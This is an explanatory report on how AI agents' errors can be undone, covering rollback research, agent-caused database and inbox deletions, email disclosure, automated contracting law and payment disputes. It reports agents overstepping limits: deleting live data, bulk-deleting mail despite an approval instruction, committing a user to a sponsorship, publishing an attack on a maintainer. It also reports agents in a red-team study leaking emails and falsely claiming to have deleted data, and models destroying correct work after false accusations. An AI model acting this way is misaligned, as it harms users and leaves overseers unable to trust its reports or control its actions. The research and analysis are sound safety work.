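*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets an agent return to an earlier point in a job. Before each action, the system saves the state of the test environment and the agent's record of the job. A language model reviews progress when the agent asks for help or at set intervals. If the model decides to go back, it looks for the latest saved point where the cause of the failure is absent, to keep as much good work as possible. The agent also keeps notes on why the abandoned attempt failed.

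The notes exclude anything that the restoration has made untrue. If the agent found a file and then moved it, the notes can record where it found the file but shouldn't list the new location as current. On three sets of test tasks, the system raised the average success rate by up to 6.57 percentage points. The researchers could fully restore those test environments, but a company can't fully restore a live database that its customers are using.

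Rollback is still uncommon in research on agents that keep information between sessions. For *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 435 works and found that only 27 offered any way to roll back decisions based on an agent's stored information. None reported how often recovery succeeded after that information had been corrupted, or what it cost. The 435 works don't cover the whole field, and they include surveys and older work on human memory, which nobody would expect to offer rollback. But Ding and colleagues searched specifically for work on rollback, so oversight alone is unlikely to explain the low number.

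Even perfectly restoring an agent to its state just before an error would often fail to fix the problem. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems and found that this would have been enough in 35. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. Yu and colleagues keep notes on past failures to prevent this.

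In one example, an agent in a simulated company has to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some files. Instead of looking for Alex, it renames the account it is using to "Alex Turner", sends its question to someone else and waits for the rest of the run. Restoring the agent to an earlier state would erase its memory of the renaming, but the account would still have the wrong name.

An agent that forgets what it did may do it again, including making a payment that has already gone through. Ordinary software avoids this by attaching an identifier to each request, so the receiving system can ignore duplicates. But an agent writes the request again, and the new wording may not match the old identifier. A rollback tool therefore needs to record outside effects and keep that record after a rollback.

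The errors in these runs were also hard to catch in time. The first error typically came about a fifth of the way through a run. In 72% of the runs, the agents' records contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but in most of those runs no agent acted on it. These results depend on annotations by Claude. Most of the runs were attempts to answer research questions, so they are better evidence of how agents notice mistakes than of damage to live systems.

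### What companies recovered after deletions

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The agent was Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*. Its request to Railway, the company's cloud provider, also wiped the backups.

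According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, Railway stored the startup's backups on the same volume as its live data, and a single request could delete both without confirmation. The agent was supposed to be working on a test system, but its access token also worked on the live one. Jer Crane, founder of the startup, PocketOS, blamed these arrangements more than the model.

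Railway at first indicated that it couldn't recover the data, and PocketOS began rebuilding what it could by hand. Within days Railway had restored the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. MITSMR Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* reports more than 30 hours of disruption, during which some of PocketOS's clients could hardly do business. Only Railway could reverse the deletion, much as only Arbitrum's council could move the stolen Kelp ether, and PocketOS couldn't have counted on Railway's help beforehand.

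Railway then extended its policy of waiting 48 hours before a deletion becomes permanent. Under the cost rule, this delay can replace human approval, provided that somebody notices the mistake in time. A developer on $90 an hour who spends 30 seconds on an approval costs 75 cents. If one deletion request in 10,000 would wipe a live database worth $50,000, and the developer would stop 80% of those, each approval saves $4 on average and is worth requiring. If the company can recover everything within 48 hours at a cost of $1,000, each approval saves only eight cents. However, the calculation must also include the losses of clients who can't work during the outage, which could make approval worthwhile again.

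Other companies recovered less of their data. The Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for the test one and destroyed it. Backups saved only part of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes how an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season of television. Months of editing were reportedly lost, and the show couldn't air.

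These cases can't show how often recovery works, because a deletion that someone quickly reverses rarely makes the news. In both database cases, the agent could reach live data while doing work meant for a test system. A token that worked only on the test system would have prevented the damage without human review. Patil and colleagues recommended this kind of confinement in 2024.

### Agents that undo correct work

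Undo tools also let an agent destroy correct work. Someone has to decide that an action was an error before reversing it, and agents can be persuaded to make that decision wrongly. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 365 tasks, in each of which a message or project file falsely blamed correct work for a problem. The agent could find the reasons for the original work but not the facts that would settle the matter, so it should have left the work alone and asked for more evidence.

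In one task, a manager blames a website's security certificate settings for a fault and asks the agent to fix it. No replacement certificate is available, so deleting the settings would stop visitors from connecting securely. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged this and deleted them anyway. Three other models left the settings in place and asked the certificate provider to check. Somebody could easily restore the settings, but visitors could not connect securely until then.

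Mao and colleagues tested 14 models in Claude Code. After a false accusation, the models damaged correct work in 12.5% (Claude Sonnet 5) to 60% (MiniMax-M2.7) of runs, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 48%. Weaker models tended to accept the blame and change the work. Stronger ones often damaged the work after finding the evidence that supported it. Agents also used the evidence less when they had just finished the work themselves, though the average damage was slightly lower then.

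The damage rate also depended on the software around the model. Grok 4.5 damaged correct work in 27% of runs in Claude Code and 43% in OpenCode, a rival coding tool. A company that measures a model's error rate in one product may therefore learn little about the risk of using it in another.

Mao and colleagues then tried three remedies on GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, which together had damaged correct work in about 42% of runs. A written rule requiring the agent to find new evidence before reversing finished work cut the rate to 13%. The rate fell to 12% with a gate that blocked irreversible actions until the agent cited such evidence or a user confirmed the action, and to 11% when the gate applied only if the agent seemed to be accepting a false accusation or overlooking the evidence. The gates let the agent work freely until it tried something destructive, so a person would have to review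 only a small part of its work.

Every accusation in these tests was false, so an agent that refused to change finished work would have scored perfectly. Mao and colleagues leave open whether the agents would repair the work if a complaint were justified.

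## AI agents sending email and making contracts

Someone who wrongly deletes a website's settings can usually restore them without help, but a sender no longer controls an email once it has reached a customer. An agent with access to a mailbox can delete messages, send ones it shouldn't, or reveal something private, and the remedies for these errors range from very good to none.

### What email providers can take back

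Deletion is the easiest email error to repair. Gmail keeps a deleted message in the trash for 30 days, according to Google's *Delete or recover Gmail messages*. In Google's business service, an administrator can restore the message for another 25 days after that (Google, *Restore a user's permanently deleted email*). If an agent empties the trash, the 30-day period is lost, and a private user has no further recovery period.

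Sending an email is much harder to undo. Google's *Send or unsend Gmail messages* lists cancellation periods of 5, 10, 20 and 30 seconds for users to choose from. After that, University of Michigan staff and students have no other way to recall a message, according to the university's *Recall an Email with Undo Send*. Outlook.com, Microsoft's personal email service, also offers up to 30 seconds. It delays the message for that time, so "undo send" cancels a message that hasn't gone out yet.

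Microsoft's business email can recall a sent message by deleting it from the recipient's mailbox. Microsoft's *Recall or replace a sent email* limits this to unopened messages within the same organisation. But *Work with Cloud-based Message Recall*, its guide for administrators, describes the limit to unopened messages as out of date, because the system now recalls opened messages too unless an administrator turns that off. It can't recall a message that the recipient has forwarded by hand.

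| What happened | Remedy | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes a Gmail message | Restore it from the trash | 30 days |
| Agent empties the trash of a business account | Administrator restores the mail | 25 days, drafts excluded |
| Agent sends a Gmail message | Cancel before it leaves | 30 seconds at most |
| Agent sends a message to a colleague on Microsoft's business service | Recall | Fails for copies forwarded by hand |
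| Agent sends a message to another company on that service | Recall, if the other company allows it | Off by default |

Cross-tenant recall, in the last row, is new. Office 365 IT Pros' *Cross-Tenant Message Recall and Duplicate DDG Detection Enhance Exchange Online Messaging* (2026) describes a trust list that lets one organisation recall messages it sent to another. Microsoft's *Introducing cross-tenant message recall in Exchange Online* explains that the receiving organisation has to turn the feature on and list the senders it trusts. Two companies that work together every day might do this, but a stranger who receives a misdirected email has no reason to.

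### An inbox that an agent kept deleting

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment work at Meta, connected her inbox to OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model act through its user's accounts. She told the agent to suggest which messages to delete and to wait for her approval. Instead, it began deleting old mail in bulk. She sent objections from her phone starting at 6:00 p.m., was still typing "stop" at 6:03, and had to run to the computer running the agent. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduced her post and described her screenshot of the exchange.

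The same instruction had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software condensed the agent's record of the job to fit the model's working memory, and her instruction to wait was lost. Patil and colleagues recommended the kind of permission that would have let the agent read mail but not delete it. That limit would still have applied, because enforcing it doesn't depend on the model's memory.

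The commands in the screenshot referred to moving messages to the trash, so Yue probably had 30 days to recover them, although her post doesn't mention whether she did. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records the event as an attempted deletion. If the agent had been sending messages instead, three minutes would have far exceeded Gmail's maximum cancellation period of 30 seconds.

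### Why nobody can recall a disclosure

In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make agents with their own email accounts misbehave. One agent disclosed its owner's emails to somebody else. Another, under pressure to keep something confidential, had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its whole email program without any reliable check that the information was gone. Some agents reported that they had deleted confidential information that was still accessible, so an owner who relies on the agent's own report may not know that there is anything to repair. Because the researchers were looking for failures, these cases don't show how common such errors are.

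Waghmare and Sufi allow a company with good backups to stop classifying some actions as irreversible, but this never applies to messages sent to outsiders. A backup can restore lost information, but it can't undo a disclosure.

Some disclosures can be made harmless afterwards. If an agent emails a password to the wrong person, the owner can change it. A bank can replace a leaked card number. But nobody can replace a leaked medical diagnosis, and commercial secrets may be just as hard to deal with. Suppose a supplier is asking $100 a unit for 10,000 units, and its agent accidentally tells the buyer that it would accept $80. The buyer now has no reason to offer more, which could cost the supplier up to $200,000. The supplier couldn't easily recover this loss, because it can't prove what price the buyer would otherwise have paid.

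### Drafts, outboxes and the price of waiting

Because email is so hard to undo once sent, a company has to allow time to cancel a message before it goes out. The strictest way is to have the agent write drafts and a person send them. This is ordinary human review, and at 30 seconds a draft, reviewing 1,000 messages a day would take more than eight hours.

An outbox can hold each message for a fixed time and then send it unless somebody cancels it. This takes less work than approving every message, because good messages need no action. Delaying the permanent deletion of a database works because customers complain as soon as their data disappears, but a waiting email has no visible effects that would prompt a complaint. An outbox delay helps only if a person or a program checks the outbox.

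Suppose an agent sends 1,000 messages a day, and one of them exposes private data, costing the company $2,000. If checks during a one-hour delay catch 60% of these leaks, the delay saves an average of $1,200 a day, or $1.20 a message, before the cost of the checks. The delay is worthwhile if slower replies cost the company 50 cents a message, but not if they cost $2, as they might when customers are waiting for an answer.

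The company would do better to delay only the risky messages. If 5% of messages, such as those with attachments or to new recipients, contain 80% of the errors, delaying those 50 messages costs $100 at the higher price and saves $960. Similarly, once an agent has read data during a session, Waghmare and Sufi's software requires approval for any message that could carry the data out, unless every recipient is on an approved list.

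Delays also add up over a conversation. If an outbox held each email for an hour, an agent that sends five replies to arrange a delivery would take at least five hours longer.

An unsent draft can be recovered only if the browser or the page has saved it. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unsent text and tried to recover it. Chromium and Firefox restored text from a plain text box but Safari didn't, and all three lost text from an editor with formatting. When the page itself saved every change, the text was restored in every browser. An agent that closes its user's browser tabs could therefore destroy unsent drafts without deleting any email.

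### When a machine can bind its user

An email can also commit its sender to a deal. The main US law on this is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999 that every state except New York has adopted. Under Section 14, an electronic agent can form a contract with a person or with another electronic agent, and two agents can do so even if no person was aware of their actions or reviewed the terms. The act defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means used to start a transaction or respond to one without a person's review, so an AI agent seems to qualify.

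Under Section 14, a contract can be valid even if no person reviewed it. Ordinary contract law still governs the terms and most questions about whether there was a valid agreement. The drafters' official comment treats the program as a tool and generally holds whoever uses it responsible for the results. It also anticipates programs that learn from experience and act autonomously, and leaves courts to adapt the definition to them.

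Section 10 contains a limited right to undo a mistaken order. Suppose a man ordering from a website types 100 instead of 10, and the site gives him no chance to check or correct the order. He can avoid the contract if he promptly tells the seller, follows reasonable instructions for returning the goods and hasn't benefited from them. The seller can't remove this right in its terms, but it can prevent the problem by adding a confirmation page.

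This right protects people from mistakes they make when dealing with somebody else's machine, so it doesn't fit mistakes made by their own. If the man's AI agent orders 100 pairs, he didn't make the error, and the agent has probably clicked through a confirmation page. He would have to rely on the general law of mistake, which usually helps only if the seller knew or should have known of the error, or if enforcing the deal would be grossly unfair. An order for 100 pairs of children's shoes to a private house might qualify, but an order for three pairs instead of two wouldn't.

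The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. As between the parties to a contract, the law attributes an automated system's action to whoever uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. An unexpected result alone doesn't change this. But article 8 stops the other party from relying on an action if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. A model law has no force until a country enacts it, and countries can leave out article 8.

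Consumers in the European Union can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, and for goods the 14 days run from delivery. The seller must refund the price and standard delivery, though the buyer may have to pay for the return. Since June 2026, online sellers have had to provide a clear way to withdraw on their websites. Nobody has to establish whether there was a mistake or who made it, so the right should work as well for an agent's order as for a person's. It doesn't cover businesses, made-to-order goods or hotel rooms booked for particular dates, so it excludes some of the tasks people are most likely to give an agent.

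### The agent that bought a sponsorship

Yao retells a *New York Times* report from March 2026 about Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a sponsorship. Heyneman said he couldn't pay. The organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

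Yao compares an AI agent to an independent contractor, whose client generally isn't liable for the methods the contractor chooses. On this view, a general request to arrange meetings doesn't authorise a five-figure payment, and the developer or the company that deployed the agent may be liable if it set no spending limit and required no confirmation. A user who knowingly gave the agent full authority to make contracts would share the blame. Yao's view conflicts with that of the UETA drafters, who saw the program as a tool.

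The two views answer partly different questions, though. Yao is mainly concerned with who should ultimately bear the loss, while the businessman wants to know whether he has a deal. He may not have known how narrow the agent's instructions were. Under article 8 of the model law, his position would depend on whether he should have realised that Heyneman didn't expect such an offer. Yao proposes that the agent describe any financially significant or legally binding act and get the user's approval first, which brings back human review for the few messages that make commitments.

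### Quoine and the trades it reversed

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide what happens when two programs make an absurd deal. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and used a program to post many of the orders on it. In April 2017, after Quoine changed some passwords, the program could no longer get prices from elsewhere and stopped posting new orders. With few orders left, the exchange's software flagged two customers who had borrowed ether as no longer having enough security for their loans, and automatically bought ether to close their positions.

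The seller was B2C2, a trading firm whose software used a preset price of about 10 bitcoins per ether when it lacked market data. The normal price was about 0.04 bitcoins. B2C2 sold roughly 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoins, about 250 times their normal value of around 12 bitcoins. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades.

A stock exchange would probably have cancelled trades at such prices under its own rules. Quoine's contract described completed orders as irreversible. Quoine had posted a document online claiming a right to cancel trades at aberrant prices, but the trial judge found that the document wasn't part of its contract with B2C2. Quoine was technically able to reverse the trades, but it was liable for breach of contract because it had no right to do so.

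Quoine also argued that the trades were void because the buyers had made a mistake and B2C2 knew it. Because programs don't know anything, the majority looked at what B2C2's programmer had known and intended when he wrote the software and up to the time of the trades. He had chosen 10 bitcoins as a precaution against missing data, not to exploit somebody he expected to be mistaken. The majority also thought the buyers were mistaken about how the exchange would work, rather than about the terms of the sale. Jonathan Mance, one of the five judges, dissented. He would have allowed the reversal because any reasonable trader who learned of the prices would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong.

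The disagreement matters more for AI agents than it did for B2C2. The majority relied on the programs being deterministic (the same input always produces the same output), so the programmer's intentions were a fair guide to what they did. A language model negotiating a price may produce a figure that nobody chose. If courts looked only at what its developer knew beforehand, they would rarely find that anyone knew of the other side's mistake, and absurd bargains would stand. Mance's approach would make such bargains easier to undo, but traders would be less sure which of their contracts would stand.

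### What Air Canada's chatbot promised

In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the error was a false statement. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, didn't allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund. It later admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading and offered him a C$200 coupon, which he turned down.

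Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". It said the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that Air Canada hadn't explained why customers should trust one page more than another. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care over what the chatbot told people, and that Moffatt, the customer, had reasonably relied on the chatbot.

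The chatbot's answer did not change the airline's fares, but the tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in compensation for negligent misrepresentation. Interest and fees brought the total to about C$812, and Moffatt waited 15 months for it. The ruling did not compensate any other travellers who may have received the same answer, and few people would take an airline to a tribunal for C$650.

### Harms with a price and harms without one

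Moffatt's loss was the difference between two fares, so money made up for it almost completely. The same is true of most losses from bad contracts. In the Quoine case, the trial judge refused to order the coins returned because bitcoin's price had risen so much, and left B2C2 to claim damages instead. Even there, the argument was about which price to use. The unwanted goods, the overpaid sponsorship and the cancelled trade all have a market price that a solvent party can pay.

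Compensation helps much less when a stranger has read someone's private messages. A court can award money, but the stranger will still know what the messages said, and the amount is hard to set because, as in Calabresi and Melamed's analysis, it is difficult to price something that has no market. Money is also a limited remedy for a damaged reputation. Yao describes a software maintainer who rejected an agent's contribution in February 2026 and then found that the agent had published a personal attack on him, which its operator hadn't reviewed. The operator could delete the post and pay damages, but people had already read it.

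Companies can let an agent buy things without human review if they cap the amount and prefer sellers who accept returns. A limit of 500 francs would have made Heyneman's problem minor. A spending limit wouldn't stop an agent from leaking a diagnosis, because sending one costs nothing. To prevent that, a company has to keep the information away from the agent, restrict whom the agent can write to, or have a person check the message before it goes out.

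## AI agents making payments

A spending limit reduces the loss from a bad purchase, but an agent may ignore a limit that exists only in its instructions. Suppose a woman tells an AI agent to buy road-running shoes for under $150, and it buys trail shoes for $180. Nobody has stolen anything, and the shop sends the pair the agent ordered. Whether she gets her money back depends largely on how the agent paid.

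Returning the shoes is the simplest remedy. If the shop takes them back and she pays $12 for postage, she loses $12 however the agent paid. The payment route matters when the shop refuses, perhaps because the shoes were on final sale. If she can resell them for only $60, she loses $120.

### Whether she authorized the payment

Regulation E, which covers debit cards, defines a transfer as unauthorized if someone other than the customer makes it without actual authority and the customer gets no benefit from it. The definition excludes transfers by anyone the customer gave their card or login to, even if that person does more than the customer allowed. Lent credit cards are treated similarly.

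According to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm briefing republished by Mondaq, the law presumes that a cardholder who gave an AI agent her card details authorized what it bought, even if the purchase went beyond her instructions.

The regulation's wording mostly supports this. It defines a person as a human being or an organisation, and an AI agent is neither. She could argue that the exclusion for people who were given the card therefore doesn't apply, but that would defeat her own claim, because an unauthorized transfer must also come from a person. A court would more likely treat the agent as her tool, or look to the company that runs it, and she gave that company her card details. Having the shoes also weakens her claim, since the bank can say she got some benefit from the payment.

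Under Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, a charge counts as authorized if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Goodwin thinks apparent authority arguably covers an AI agent that exceeded its instructions. If so, the $50 cap on a cardholder's liability for unauthorized charges probably doesn't apply to a purchase the agent wasn't told to make.

But credit card customers can also dispute a charge under Regulation Z, which treats it as a billing error if the customer or her "designee" didn't accept the goods, or if the merchant didn't deliver them as agreed. Goodwin says this makes it easier for the customer to back out of a purchase, and that in practice the merchant bears the loss.

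That reading may be too generous to her. "As agreed" refers to her deal with the shop, and the agent agreed to buy trail shoes. She could send the shoes back at once and say she never accepted them, but state law determines what counts as acceptance, and a buyer ordinarily can't reject goods that match the contract. She would have to argue that there was no contract because the agent had no authority to spend $180. The shop would reply that it had no way of knowing her limit. The word "designee" could also hurt her if a court decided the agent was one, especially for something like a software licence, which an agent could accept the moment it arrived.

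The shop may still lose in practice, because the penalties for frequent disputes can lead it to give up a case it could have won. Goodwin also warns that a customer who merely dislikes the agent's choice has a reason to claim a failure of delivery.

### The same shoes on four routes

With a credit card, she can withhold the $180 during the dispute, and if she wins, a chargeback normally passes the loss to the shop.

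With a debit card, the $180 has already left her account, and she has narrower legal grounds for getting it back. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E* describes errors such as a transfer that the bank failed to identify properly. Receiving shoes she didn't want isn't on the regulation's list. The list does include incorrect transfers, but the bank moved the sum the shop requested. Her bank may still try to recover the money under the card network's rules, which can go further than the law. The networks' "zero liability" promises won't help, because they cover only unauthorized payments.

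A user whose AI agent pays by bank transfer has even less protection than one whose agent pays by debit card. Regulation E covers payments through services such as Zelle but not wires, according to Bankrate, a consumer finance site. A Zelle payment by an agent therefore raises the same question as a debit card payment, whether the user authorized it, but the user can't seek a chargeback through a card network. A wire would usually be binding under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, and Britain's refund rule wouldn't help if nobody had defrauded the user.

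A stablecoin payment is final. The issuer can freeze stolen tokens, but it has no reason to do so when an agent buys the wrong pair of shoes. *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026) argues that nobody currently has to repay a user whose agent misreads an instruction and loses her money. She could protect herself by using escrow, if the shop agrees. She could also put only $150 in the agent's wallet, which would stop it from buying the wrong pair for $180 but not for $140.

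| Route | Who can return the money | Time limit | Who bears the loss if the shop refuses a return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card | Issuer, through a chargeback, or the shop | 60 days after the statement to dispute, then up to 90 days to resolve | Usually the shop if the dispute succeeds, otherwise the customer |
| Debit card | The shop, or the bank if network rules allow | 60 days to report an error, then 10 business days, or up to 90 days with provisional credit | Usually the customer |
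| Bank transfer | The shop | Whatever the shop allows | The customer |
| Stablecoin | The shop, by sending a new payment | Whatever the shop allows | The customer |

A shopper should approve her agent's purchases herself when doing so saves her more, on average, than her time is worth. Suppose the agent gets one purchase in 100 wrong, she would catch 80% of the mistakes, and each approval takes 30 seconds of her time, worth 20 cents. Approval saves an average of about 10 cents per purchase if she can return the wrong shoes for $12, and 96 cents if she can't return them and loses $120. She should therefore let the agent buy returnable shoes unsupervised but approve final-sale pairs herself.

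Banks have been warier of agents than card networks have. The National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* reports that in October 2026 JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Charles Schwab said they don't let outside agents log in to customers' accounts and move money. Wells Fargo allows agents at the customer's risk, and its new terms treat everything an agent does as authorized by the customer. Chase's terms will be similar from January 2027.

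These terms may change less than they seem to, because the Electronic Fund Transfer Act doesn't let customers waive the rights it gives them. The terms add nothing if the law already counts an agent's mistake as authorized, and they probably can't override a court that decides otherwise.

Banks are keeping agents away from payments that are hard to reverse, which fits the weak claim that recourse widens the range of decisions firms automate. But they have other reasons for caution. An agent that logs in with a customer's password looks exactly like the customer to the bank's systems, which makes theft harder to detect. Agents could also move savings to accounts that pay more interest, which could cost banks $47 billion a year by one estimate.

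### What the card networks have added

Visa and Mastercard announced programmes for agent payments in 2025 and have since added rules and tests. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) dates Visa's new framework to 18 April 2026. According to Goodwin's briefing on Mondaq, a company offering agent payments must register with Visa, verify and authenticate the customer's instruction, enforce limits that match it, and keep records.

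According to *When the first agent purchase gets disputed*, a newsletter from the technology vendor TinyFish, Visa requires order confirmations to be kept for 120 days. That may be too short, because someone who buys on the first day of a 30-day billing cycle can dispute the charge as late as day 90, and the issuer may then take another 90 days to decide.

Visa says in its own releases that its Agentic Ready programme lets banks test agent payments with live cards and real merchants. It also says that Payment Passkeys, which confirm a customer's identity, link each payment to a verified user and her "explicit instruction". Rai (2026) reports in *Agentic payments need clear consent and security rules* that another Visa system, the Trusted Agent Protocol, helps shops check who an agent is and what it may do.

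Mastercard and Google have developed Verifiable Intent, a tamper-proof record of what a customer told her agent. Greenwood, an analyst at Juniper Research, says it could give merchants, agent operators and customers the evidence to settle a chargeback. But a shop may have no such record if neither company is involved in the sale.

In April 2026 American Express announced tools for developers and a commitment to protect cardholders from charges caused by the errors of registered agents. The company's *The next generation of commerce* limits this protection to its American credit cards and to cases where the agent has sent American Express the customer's authenticated instruction. The customer must first try to return the goods where possible. The protection then covers the full price and other reasonable charges caused by the error, which might include postage.

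Mușat (2026) reports in *American Express's ACE Developer Kit* that merchants will be protected from chargebacks when the agent made the mistake. American Express will presumably absorb the loss unless it can recover the money from the agent's provider. If it pays out of its fees, it will be pooling losses from agent errors as card companies already pool losses from fraud.

The commitment is still a promise about the future. American Express reserves the right to change the terms and hasn't published the full conditions. In October it released a detailed design, called Intent Intelligence, for recording customers' instructions, but ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026) reports that nobody is using it in live payments yet.

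### How a signed instruction would settle the dispute

The Paypers' *American Express publishes Intent Intelligence framework* describes a system in which the customer tells the agent what she wants, and the software records her instruction with any limits, such as the shop and the maximum price. She proves her identity and approves the record. The system then creates an identification number for the instruction and a token that represents its main limits. The agent uses the token to obtain a payment credential, which replaces her card number at checkout and works only within the limits she approved.

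The $180 purchase should therefore fail at checkout. Blocking it there is better for everyone than disputing it later and requires no human review of the purchase itself.

The software can easily check the price and the shop, because both appear in an ordinary payment request. Infobae's *Crean un sistema para frenar compras no autorizadas por humanos* (2026) gives the company's example of a customer who asks for white Nike shoes in size 9, but the agent sends the order to Adidas. The system would block that order. It would be harder to stop an agent from buying the wrong Nikes from a shop the customer had approved, because payment requests usually don't list the items. American Express plans a service that lets issuers see the contents of the shopping cart, but it was still under development in April.

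Suppose the agent had instead bought the trail shoes for $140, so that the payment went through. A dispute could then proceed as follows.

1. The issuer finds the signed instruction and confirms that the customer approved it. It says road-running shoes for under $150.
2. The issuer compares the instruction with the agent's order. The price is within the limit, but the agent ordered trail shoes, so it broke the instruction.
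3. The issuer compares the order with what the shop sent. They match, so the shop did its job.
4. The customer starts a return, and American Express covers what she can't recover.

If the agent had ordered road shoes and the shop had sent trail shoes, the third step would have shown that the shop was at fault, and an ordinary chargeback would have followed. If the order and delivery had both matched the instruction, her complaint would have meant only that she had changed her mind. According to Mușat, American Express would treat the purchase as fraud if a criminal had taken control of the agent.

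Until now, a card issuer could learn what a customer had wanted only by asking her after the purchase, when she had a reason to misremember. A signed instruction makes false complaints harder to make and honest ones easier to prove. But even if the record shows that the agent was at fault, the law may count the payment as authorized, so the customer could still bear the loss unless the issuer has promised to cover it, as American Express has.

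### When the instruction was vague

Most people don't give exact specifications when they shop. If she had asked for "good running shoes under $150", nobody could show from the record that trail shoes were wrong. American Express says claims may fail if the instruction used subjective terms such as "best" or "really nice". Laurence Booth, who runs Trust Payments and used to work at American Express, told ABC Money that establishing what a customer authorized in such cases is a challenge for the whole industry.

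Even a careful instruction leaves things out. In Goodwin's example, an agent books a connecting flight within every limit the traveller set, but leaves her one hour to clear customs and check her bags again. She could reasonably say that she didn't ask for a ticket she can't use, and the agent's provider could say that it followed her instruction exactly. Her signature proves what she approved, but it can't settle this dispute because the instruction didn't say how much time she needed between flights.

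The record may also be wrong. If she says "around $150" and the software records a limit of $200, she may approve the higher limit without noticing, much as Citibank's checker clicked "yes" to a payment he had misunderstood, and her signature would then count against her. The record also doesn't show why the agent chose one pair over another, so an engineer trying to prevent the next mistake also needs the agent's log.

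The provider could ask the customer more questions before it buys. Goodwin points out that making users approve every shop's terms would reduce the risk but also make the product less attractive. Customers would again have to review each purchase.

### Rules that lag behind the agents

According to The Paypers, Chargebacks911 argues that the industry is deploying agent payments without working out how to handle disputes. Its chief technology officer says fraud systems were trained to recognise human behaviour, which agents don't show. The company sells dispute-management software, so it benefits if merchants worry about disputes.

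PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) describes principles published by six banks, including Bank of America and NatWest. The banks say that liability is unclear and that dispute procedures leave out some of the parties involved. They also worry that providers could steer customers to payment methods with weaker safeguards. Banks have their own reason to prefer cards and accounts to stablecoins, but the concern is fair, since a customer may not even know which payment method her agent chose. Mike Lozanoff, who runs merchant services at JPMorgan Chase, told Payments Dive that the rules for agents' mistakes "are not fully formed yet".

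Greenwood points out that nobody has said whether a shop can win a dispute by proving that it delivered what the agent ordered, or must also prove that the customer gave the agent permission to buy it. The shop also loses evidence it would normally have, such as the customer's device and location. Visa's Compelling Evidence rule relies on matching such details to earlier purchases, so it may be of little use when an agent places the order from a server.

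The gap has caused little harm so far. In April the American Express executive Luke Gebb told Fortune (2026) that there had probably been as many press releases about agent purchases as transactions. Infobae reports that by October the company had seen no rise in disputes because of agents. PYMNTS found that only 24% of customers would let an agent both shop and pay, and that customers were much less comfortable delegating an irreversible decision. This is modest evidence for the consent part of the recourse thesis, though survey answers may not predict what people do once agents become convenient.

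At a conference held by The Clearing House, a bank-owned payments company, panellists discussed how banks could verify what a shopper had delegated. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), published on 19 November, reports that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorized. If an agent spent $180 on shoes despite a $150 limit, the bank would see a valid payment to a real shop but not the limit. An agent with a bank login might also have access to far more of the account than it needs to buy shoes.

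An enforcement attorney from New York said that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. Calabresi's reasoning supports this because only the provider could easily have prevented the mistake. The customer gave a clear instruction, the shop filled the order it received, and the bank paid a valid request. The provider can also correct the fault for all its customers at once.

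Nirav Kamdar, Amazon Pay's chief technology officer, says in Lukka (2026), in *BFSI Summit*, that the customer could be responsible for a loss if she failed to set suitable limits, while the regulated company behind the agent could be responsible if the agent broke them. This division is fair in the case of the $180 shoes but harder on the traveller with the one-hour connection, who is less able than the provider to foresee an agent's mistakes.

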